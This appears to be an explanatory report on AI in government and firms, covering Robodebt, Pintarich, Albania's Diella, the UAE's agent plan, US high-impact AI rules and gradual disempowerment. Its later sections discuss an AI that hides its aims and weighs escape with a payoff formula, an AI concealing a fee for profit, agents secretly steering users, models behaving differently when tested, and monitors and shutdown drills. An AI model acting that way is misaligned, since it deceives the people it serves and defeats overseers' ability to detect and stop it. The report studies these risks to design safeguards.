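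Citizens also can't switch to a competitor, as a customer who dislikes Luna's prices can switch to another gift shop. An unemployed person has no rival benefits office to apply to. Statutes also give agencies powers that companies lack, such as the power to tax people, cancel visas and recover debts. In return, agencies face more oversight. Ministers answer to the legislature for what agencies do, courts review it, auditors examine the spending, and ombudsmen investigate complaints. Most of these controls were designed on the assumption that an official made the decision.

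### Who may use a public power

A statute normally gives a power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a department. That person generally cannot pass it on unless the legislature allows it. Ministers can't personally decide every case, so in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may decide in a minister's name. One reason was that the minister answers to Parliament for them.

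This reasoning is hard to apply to software, because software is not an official and nobody can discipline it. An official can use a calculator to work out a benefit. But if an AI decides whether a family's hardship is serious enough for an emergency payment, it is arguably making a judgment that the legislature entrusted to a person.

Having a human approve each recommendation may not solve the problem. Courts in Britain and Australia can strike down a decision if the official did what someone else wanted instead of exercising their own judgment. This is stricter than company law, under which a sole director can usually approve everything an AI proposes. But it can be hard to prove that an official didn't exercise judgment. The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that whoever decides a case must consider the evidence, but in 1941, in the same dispute, it said that courts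 should not normally question officials about how they reached their conclusions. An official who signed 500 AI drafts in an afternoon might therefore have acted unlawfully without anyone being able to show it.

Courts review whether an agency had the power to act, followed a fair procedure, considered the relevant factors and reached a conclusion that a reasonable agency could reach. Many statutes also require agencies to give reasons, because without them a person can hardly tell whether there are grounds to challenge a decision. An AI could write these reasons in seconds, but they might not be why it made the decision.

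### Pintarich and the letter that decided nothing

An Australian taxpayer, Mr. Pintarich, owed A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, according to Accountants Daily. He asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer used a computer template to produce a letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described in the letter as including the estimated interest. The letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name in the signature block, according to *‘It is a bad look’*. Pintarich paid the sum. The tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the interest, and in May 2016 it made what it regarded as its real decision.

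In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges agreed with the tax office. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The tax office's letter looked like an expression of a conclusion, but no official had reached one. The letter's template did not let the officer edit the text.

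Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as computers take over work that once needed human thought. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also argues for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The majority's rule protects the public from some expensive mistakes. If every faulty template bound the tax office, one error could waive the debts of thousands of people. But the rule causes problems for an agency run by AI, which might make a million determinations a year without an official reaching a conclusion about any of them. People could not safely rely on the agency's approval of their claims. Those it refused might have no "decision" to challenge under the usual review statute, although a court might still declare that they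 owed no debt or order the agency to decide properly.

A later court could limit *Pintarich* to letters that misstate what an official intended. An agency that deliberately built a system to decide cases would then struggle to deny that it had decided them.

### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

Legislatures can remove the doubt by statute, and some did so long before modern AI:

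| Statute | What it allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, section 6A | A program's decision counts as the department head's | The program is under the department head's control |
| Australia's Migration Act 1958, sections 495A and 495B | A program's decision counts as the minister's; the minister can substitute a more favorable one if the program malfunctioned | The program is under the minister's control |
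| Britain's Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | A computer can make decisions that belong to the minister | An officer is responsible for operating the computer |

The law now attributes to department heads thousands of decisions they have never seen. This gives a refused claimant a decision to appeal and an office-holder to name, but it also means that a head with no effective control could still be the official decision-maker.

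The word "control" in the Australian statutes might prevent this. A court could read it as requiring the department to understand the program and be able to change and stop it. Under that reading, a model's decisions might be invalid if an outside supplier had updated it without telling the department. No court seems to have ruled this way, and a department would argue that control means only having signed the contract for the software.

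These statutes also don't make an unlawful decision lawful. Section 6A covered Australia's benefits department throughout Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that was still unlawful.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays unemployment benefits fortnightly, and recipients had to report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2015 the department compared those reports with tax office records, which often gave only a total for the year. If the figures did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the system spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights.

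Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging put her income at A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and would have had to repay most of what she had received. To prove otherwise, she might have had to find payslips from years earlier.

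Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. Under Robodebt, the department looked into as many as 20,000 a week. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to SBS, which also reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who never paid.

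The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion. InQueensland (2023) reports that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, so it lost A$565 million before compensation.

Officials had several chances to stop it:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging probably did not fit the law | The proposal went to Cabinet with a statement that no new law was needed |
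| 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against averaged debts in five cases | The department did not appeal and kept using the method |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | The department never asked for a final version |
| 2019 | Legal Aid lawyers took two recipients' cases to the Federal Court | The department dropped the first debt, then conceded the second case in November |

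A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later heard 115 witnesses, according to The New Daily (2023). In the commission's July 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", the Goulburn Post reported.

### What happened to the people in charge

Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister when Cabinet approved the scheme and later prime minister, failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. Morrison rejected every finding against him as "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", The Conversation reports. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department from 2011 to 2017, did nothing of substance when she learned of evidence that averaging was illegal. According to The Northern Daily Leader, the government suspended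 Campbell without pay from a later defense post, and she resigned.

In September 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*). It named only Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, who said she had worked to end the scheme. The inquiry wrote in its report that some of the officials had "lost their objectivity" in pursuing a government priority (The New Daily, 2024, *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report*). It could not penalise people who had already left the public service.

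The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated Morrison and five officials. It found that two of the officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but made no such finding against Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The Canberra Daily reports that all the investigations Holmes recommended are now complete. Nobody appears to have faced criminal charges.

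The victims' 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Taxpayers funded both. The disciplinary findings came nine years after the scheme began, too late to influence an official worried about meeting this year's savings target.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, mostly between 2005 and 2019. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a statistical model trained on past cases to help choose whom to check, and for several years the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who reviewed applications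 with high risk scores were not told the reasons for those scores.

Australia's tribunal ruled early on against debts calculated from averaged income, but the highest administrative court in the Netherlands accepted all-or-nothing demands for repayment of childcare benefits until 2019, so parents who appealed often lost. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after that year's election.

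Both countries had human ministers and agency heads throughout, and legislatures and courts that could question them. These cases are therefore good evidence that having a human in charge doesn't by itself prevent mass injustice. They are much weaker evidence about modern AI, because Robodebt used simple arithmetic and the mistake was in a policy that people chose and then defended. An AI that checked each person's payslips might well have made fewer errors.

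In other ways an AI-run agency could be harder to correct. Because Robodebt applied one simple formula to everyone, lawyers could challenge the whole scheme through a single recipient's case. If an AI weighed each case differently, there might be no common method to challenge. Some department staff also warned their managers and spoke to journalists, and an AI-run agency would have few staff who could do this.

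### Albania's virtual minister

Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that an AI called Diella would be a minister and eventually decide public tenders, so that nobody could bribe the decision-maker. The country's information agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI to help people use government services online (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

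Diella, Albania's AI "virtual minister", is not legally a minister, because the constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only citizens are. The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so he is accountable for it. Public bodies are still responsible for their own tenders under procurement law, and their officials sign the contracts. It is unclear whether Diella has decided any tenders.

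In December 2025 prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest over alleged bid-rigging. The investigation was still open on Diella's first anniversary, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026) reports that it also concerns alleged cooperation with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

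The allegations concern people at the agency, not the software's decisions, so they do not show that Diella is corrupt. They do undermine the argument for an AI minister, because an AI that can't take bribes still depends on people who can, including those who configure it and write the requirements for each tender. A corrupt official could specify a product that only one company sells, and the AI would then choose that company even if it worked as intended.

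Rama told the UN General Assembly on September 25, 2026 that Albania created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Albania could easily support that claim by publishing every tender along with Diella's recommendation and the official's final choice. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The decree formally puts the prime minister in charge, but a prime minister has little time to examine tenders.

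### The Emirates' plan for half the government

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal government services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

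The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes a more cautious scheme, in which officials set priorities and keep judgment over "consequential matters". The first agents work on procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The government's announcements do not define "consequential", and a business would certainly consider its own tax audit to be so.

The minister or chief of each ministry or agency heads a team to carry out the change, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, so every agency has an identifiable senior human. But the April announcement also said the government would assess ministers and agency heads on how quickly they adopt AI. The person best placed to halt a faulty system would then have a personal reason to keep it running, as Australian officials had when they were expected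 to deliver savings.

The plan also covers finance, procurement, human resources and internal audit, according to Aletihad (2026). Agents that audit other agents' purchases may make the same mistakes. Another target is to make complex decisions ten times faster. An official who now spends an hour on such a decision would have six minutes, unless the AI did nearly all the work.

In September the UAE Cabinet approved an adviser system with 32 AI assistants that analyze policies and legislation and follow up on ministers' decisions, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). On November 25 it approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. A public assistant, Mira, is due in March 2027, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (Gulf News, 2026). The strategy's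 target is to run at least 90 percent of the agents on secure government infrastructure. This should make it harder for suppliers to switch a service off, but ministries may still depend on suppliers to understand and update the models. So far 17 outside partners have joined the platform, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

Outside checks look weak. The UAE's legislature is advisory, and only half its members are elected. A March review by the AI Justice Atlas (2026) found that the general guidelines on AI, including those for government services, were not binding. A speaker quoted by Aletihad (2026) in August said that governments need practical frameworks for accountability in automated decisions. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) classed the plan as a hazard in April, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm but nobody had reported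 any. Most public information since then has come from the government, so the lack of reported harm is not very reassuring.

### American rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Having an official sign the decision doesn't by itself avoid this classification, because the AI's output may still be a principal basis for the decision.

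Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum standards for such systems. They must:

- test the system first and write an impact assessment, in which someone signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system and train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
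- stop using a system that doesn't meet the standards.

Having an official sign for the risk is useful. During Robodebt, officials could each assume that someone else had checked the law, which would have been harder if one of them had signed.

The rules have large exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a standard if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Limited pilots can be exempt, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. A refused applicant probably could not sue an agency merely for ignoring the memorandum, and a future administration could withdraw it without Congress. Applicants have more dependable rights under older statutes and the constitutional guarantee of due process, which apply whether or not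 the agency uses AI.

### Which duties work when a human signs

When an AI runs a benefits agency and a human head formally signs its decisions, a duty to give reasons helps most if it requires the agency to state the facts behind each decision as well as explain it. If each Robodebt notice had listed the income assumed for every fortnight, the woman in the example would have seen A$1,000 beside fortnights when she had no job. She could have spotted the error without understanding the software, and the agency could not have hidden it behind a well-written explanation.

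A right to appeal to a person helps those who use it, but most people don't. If an agency wrongly charged 500,000 people and 2 percent of them appealed successfully, 490,000 would still owe the money. People charged under Robodebt could appeal to an independent tribunal, but the department accepted its losses in individual cases and continued the scheme. Legislators could require an agency that loses such a case either to appeal within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. As the Dutch case shows, this works only if the judges interpret the law correctly.

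Lawyers and journalists can use public registers to find out which systems exist. US agencies publish yearly lists of their uses of AI, and the Dutch government has a register of algorithms. From December 10, 2026, Australian agencies covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. Registers would probably have done little to stop Robodebt, since critics had publicly described its averaging method by early 2017. They are more useful for systems that nobody outside the agency has noticed, if someone checks for missing entries.

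The power to halt the system matters most, and someone outside the agency must hold it as well as the agency's head. The ministers and department heads responsible for Robodebt could have stopped it at any time but had political reasons not to. If the tribunal's first ruling against a debt calculated by income averaging, in March 2017, had automatically paused collection of all such debts until a higher court ruled, many people would have been spared more than two years of unlawful demands.

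Halting a benefits agency could also leave people without money for rent, so the law should specify what happens during a halt. Existing payments could continue at their last level while debt collection and cancellations stop, and the agency would need enough trained staff to handle new claims by hand.

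## How control could move while the rules are obeyed

An organization could meet every rule on the day it opens and lose effective control of its AI a few years later without anyone breaking the law. Suppose the AI-run lender starts with a capable officer, a working stop switch and 60 human underwriters who can decide loans without the AI. Five years later, it still has the officer and the switch, but hardly anyone who could decide loans if she stopped the AI.

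### How the officer loses control

The change might begin with good decisions. Suppose the officer is right in 95 percent of difficult cases and the AI in 90 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether to lend, she is right 68 percent of the time, so she should usually overrule it. If a better model raises the AI's figure to 98 percent, she is right in only 28 percent of disagreements and should usually defer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that deference is not in itself disempowering. But an officer who defers for good reasons looks just like one who has stopped reading the cases.

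Paying people to stay alert also becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes. If checking a case properly takes €5 of effort and one decision in 100 is wrong, a reward of €500 per mistake found covers the effort. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the reward has to be €50,000. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which firms may prefer a less reliable AI for this reason.

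The underwriters then gradually leave. If a fifth of those remaining go each year and the lender replaces none, about 20 are left after five years, and they cost €1.4 million a year at €70,000 each. Suppose an AI failure would cost the lender €10 million without them and nothing with them. Keeping them saves money only if the yearly chance of failure is above 14 percent, so if the AI is more reliable than that, they look like a waste of money.

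In a theoretical model by Singh and colleagues, involving people in work that AI does better lowers output today but preserves skills the firm may need later. Competition for workers can counteract drift in the model, because workers who can easily change jobs prefer employers that build their skills. A firm may therefore keep its better staff involved to attract them.

The lender doesn't count the harm to applicants if the officer finds a fault but is afraid to stop the AI. That is a reason for the law to require more human backup than a company would choose for itself.

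By the fifth year the officer still has her title, her salary and her legal powers, but she can no longer stop or replace the AI without unacceptable losses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as self-reinforcing dependence, in which AI-run operations set a pace that only more AI can match. Switching the AI off would not bring the underwriters back. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the lost skills and confidence that remain a problem after an organization removes an AI system.

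### How much of this anyone has observed

The best evidence on delegation comes from the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while humans supervised and approved the result. People at Anthropic read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its AI monitors flag each week. Humans still set the main research directions and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Claude sessions there spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a human, which creates strong pressure to delegate more.

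These companies are unusual. Anthropic studied the use of AI agents in early 2026 and found them common in software development but rare in other fields, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Evidence on how often people overrule AI is harder to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approved 93 percent of its requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, but most of those requests may have been harmless. Experiments with bad requests are more informative. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved at least 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. Pistillo and colleagues cite another trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

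*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that no statistic exists for how often people across the economy reverse the work of AI agents, and lists the nearest substitutes. For example, clinicians override about 90 percent of the automated alerts in their software, but dismissing an interruption is different from reversing delegated work. The figure still shows that people can overrule a machine with as little thought as they give to approving its output.

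Some evidence suggests that people who use AI get worse at working without it. After AI became routine in colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why critics doubt that this shows lost skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after AI became routine differed, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. Singh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which high school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, once it was removed, scored below classmates who had never used it.

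Other evidence comes from people's own accounts. About half of the business leaders in a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey said they already saw staff losing skills. A recruiter interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT."

No published study appears to have tested whether a company that left most of its decisions to AI could still operate without it, or to have followed a named officer for several years to see whether their control declined. Each step toward the officer's loss of control is plausible, and some have partial support, but the whole sequence is still a prediction.

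According to the research review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), people are especially likely to accept a machine's errors uncritically when they have little individual accountability. This finding favors rules that name a responsible person.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. It has six steps:

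1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
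5. Problems in one system spread to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could permanently lose influence over their future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

The second step, which is the least familiar, includes the power of staff to object or resign. An AI-run lender has mostly removed that power. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that keeps people involved may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may therefore hand decisions to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law".

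Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. A state that earned most of its money from AI would need its citizens less and might heed them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to those that live on oil revenue, and argues that a tax on AI should be in place before governments lose interest in their citizens' needs. But Norway has a great deal of oil, and its government still listens to voters, probably because the country was a democracy before it found oil.

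Tom Davidson, who studies risks from AI, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. Humans would still own the companies, he argues, so the profits would go to them, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they themselves lost power if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He adds that a gradual problem would leave time to respond, and that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be a great improvement.

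Much of this reply assumes that formal rights will keep their force, which they may not. The British government still acts in the king's name, although the king decides almost nothing. But British kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, so the example also supports people who expect a fight over control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organized resistance. People who lose their jobs to AI-run companies, for example, can vote, strike and sue.

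Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), suggested that a peaceful loss of human power might be good, as the decline of the aristocracy was. But the aristocracy's power passed to other humans, so the comparison holds only if AI systems would also do something worthwhile with power. In a follow-up, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers tend to turn the argument into a more familiar one about AI risk. Some critics may do this, but Davidson gives reasons to think the familiar risks are larger.

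The critics are right that people can delegate decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans routinely do this while keeping ways to change the goals and rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For lawmakers, whether people can still change an AI's goals and take the work back therefore matters more than how many decisions it makes.

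### Where the control goes

If the lender's officer loses control, someone or something else may gain it, and the right remedy depends on which:

| Who gains control | What might happen at the lender | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | It pursues an aim nobody gave it, and nobody notices or can stop it | Limits and a stop switch that the AI cannot change |
| The model's developer | An update changes who gets loans at hundreds of lenders at once | Notice of updates, and a right to keep the old version while testing the new one |
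| The cloud provider | It raises its prices or threatens to cut the lender off | An exit plan, records in a portable format and a backup provider |
| A dominant owner | One person buys many lenders and no longer needs staff who might object | Competition law, disclosure of owners, and decisions that need several people's consent |

Some of these remedies conflict. A developer that can shut its model down everywhere can protect against a rogue AI, but it also gains power over every customer. A stop test would show that a dominant owner could halt the AI, but that offers little protection if the owner is the one misusing it.

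The law is most developed for cloud providers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But using two cloud providers does not help much if the same model runs on both. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to vary how they train their models, so that AIs do not all have the same goals.

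### What law can do in four cases

Law works best against careless humans because they have money and a reputation to lose. Liability, compulsory insurance and a named officer who can stop the AI should work fairly well against them, if there is enough money to pay victims and a human the court can find.

An AI that breaks rules for profit is harder to deal with. Suppose the lender's AI discovers that hiding a fee earns an extra €3 million a year, and the owner never asks where the money came from. Fining the company may not be enough, because the owner may already have withdrawn the money. The law should therefore make owners return such profits even if they knew nothing about the scheme, since otherwise they benefit from not asking. The law can probably do a fair amount about such schemes if regulators detect them and owners cannot hide behind hundreds of companies.

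When control shifts slowly, nobody commits an offense, so there is nothing to punish. Nobody told the underwriters to leave in order to weaken the officer, and no applicant has been harmed yet. By the time one is, the officer can truthfully show that she had every power the law required. Legislators would need to require companies to remain able to pause their AI and continue their essential work, so that losing this ability would itself break the law. This could work fairly well, but only if regulators check for that ability before anything goes wrong.

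Deterrence fails against a highly capable misaligned AI that hides its aims or expects to escape punishment. Let q be its chance of permanently escaping human control, G the value it puts on escape, and A the assets it would lose if it failed. Trying to escape is worthwhile when

q × G > (1 − q) × A.

If the AI runs a company worth €10 million and values escape at €1 billion, it would expect to gain from trying to escape once its chance of success passes about 1 percent. A larger fine would not change this. Until that point the AI would obey the law, so years of good conduct would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

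If the company grew to €100 million, the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. This supports the argument behind the A-corp that a prosperous AI has more to lose. But a richer company could also buy more computing power, so its chance of success would probably rise too.

Testing may not reveal such an AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also worry that a misaligned AI doing AI research could pass its aims on to its successors. METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and that protection weakens as models improve.

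Legal rules can still slow such an AI down. Separate software can cap the money and computing power it uses, and the law can reserve certain decisions for humans. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions that only humans may authorize, such as starting large training runs and reducing oversight of AI agents. The companies would also disclose any case where an AI made one of these decisions anyway.

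Rules that require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside evaluators access can also expose a misaligned AI sooner. It also matters how quickly an AI is stopped once it is flagged. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An automatic pause would have stopped the run at the first flag.

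The law can also protect people's ability to refuse. Banks can decline a payment, employees can decline an order, and a government can order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. A shutdown order is useful only if somebody can carry it out without the AI's cooperation and the public can manage without the service. Against an AI far more capable than the people overseeing it, all these rules might only delay a loss of control, which would still help if developers used the time to make their models safer.

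### Testing for drift

The most obvious measure of drift, how often people overrule the AI, is misleading by itself. The rate should fall as the AI improves, and a company could raise it by reversing trivial decisions. Regulators would learn more by repeating harder tests every year and comparing the results:

| Test | Sign of drift | How a company might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Plant bad proposals among the AI's real ones | The officer rejects a smaller share than before | Warn the officer, or use another AI to find them |
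| Cut off the AI without the supplier's help | Stopping takes longer, or essential work fails | Prepare for a known date |
| Have people work without the AI for a period | They handle fewer cases or make more mistakes | Hire temporary experts |
| Move one service to another supplier's model | The move takes longer or loses records | Choose the easiest service |

Planting more proposals makes it easier to tell a real decline in the officer's catch rate from chance. A fall from 40 out of 50 caught one year to 25 out of 50 the next is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 8 out of 10 to 5 out of 10 could easily be.

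To make cheating harder, the regulator should choose the test dates and cases. American clinical laboratories already have to process real patients' samples alongside test samples whose contents are known to the regulator's program but not to the laboratory. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well people do in ordinary work, because both humans and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a shutdown drill, inspectors should therefore cut off the AI's access from outside, because an AI that obeys an order to stop in a drill might not obey a real one.

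Kulveit and colleagues also propose economy-wide metrics, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These could show whether control is shifting from people to AI at many companies at once, which a test of a single lender would miss.

Drills can be expensive. If the lender's 20 remaining underwriters each handle 160 applications in a day without the AI, 46,800 of the usual 50,000 will have to wait. If each delay loses the lender €20 in profit, the day costs it €936,000. The lender could spend less by cutting off the AI for an hour to test the switch, and having people decide 1,000 applications every day. Seven underwriters could handle those applications for about €490,000 a year. They would also keep their skills, and the lender could compare their decisions with the AI's.

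Singh and colleagues describe similar practices that some institutions already use, including areas where staff work without AI and a minimum number of cases a new employee must handle unaided before getting access to it.

Another objection is that, if the AI really is better, the 1,000 applicants whom humans assess each day will get worse decisions. The lender could reduce this harm by having the AI check the humans' decisions before sending them out. Where a mistake could be fatal, hospital staff should practice on simulated patients. A gift shop needs only an occasional afternoon of selling without the AI, because closing it would do little harm.

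A company that pays for all this will lose business to rivals that don't, so the tests have to apply to every company in the same market. Because states compete for company registrations, each government should make the tests a condition of doing business in its territory, wherever a company was formed.

A company that fails a test should face an automatic consequence, such as a ban on new lending until it passes. If the regulator could choose whether to act, it might keep postponing action against a lender that a million people rely on, and each delay would give the lender more time to become impossible to stop.
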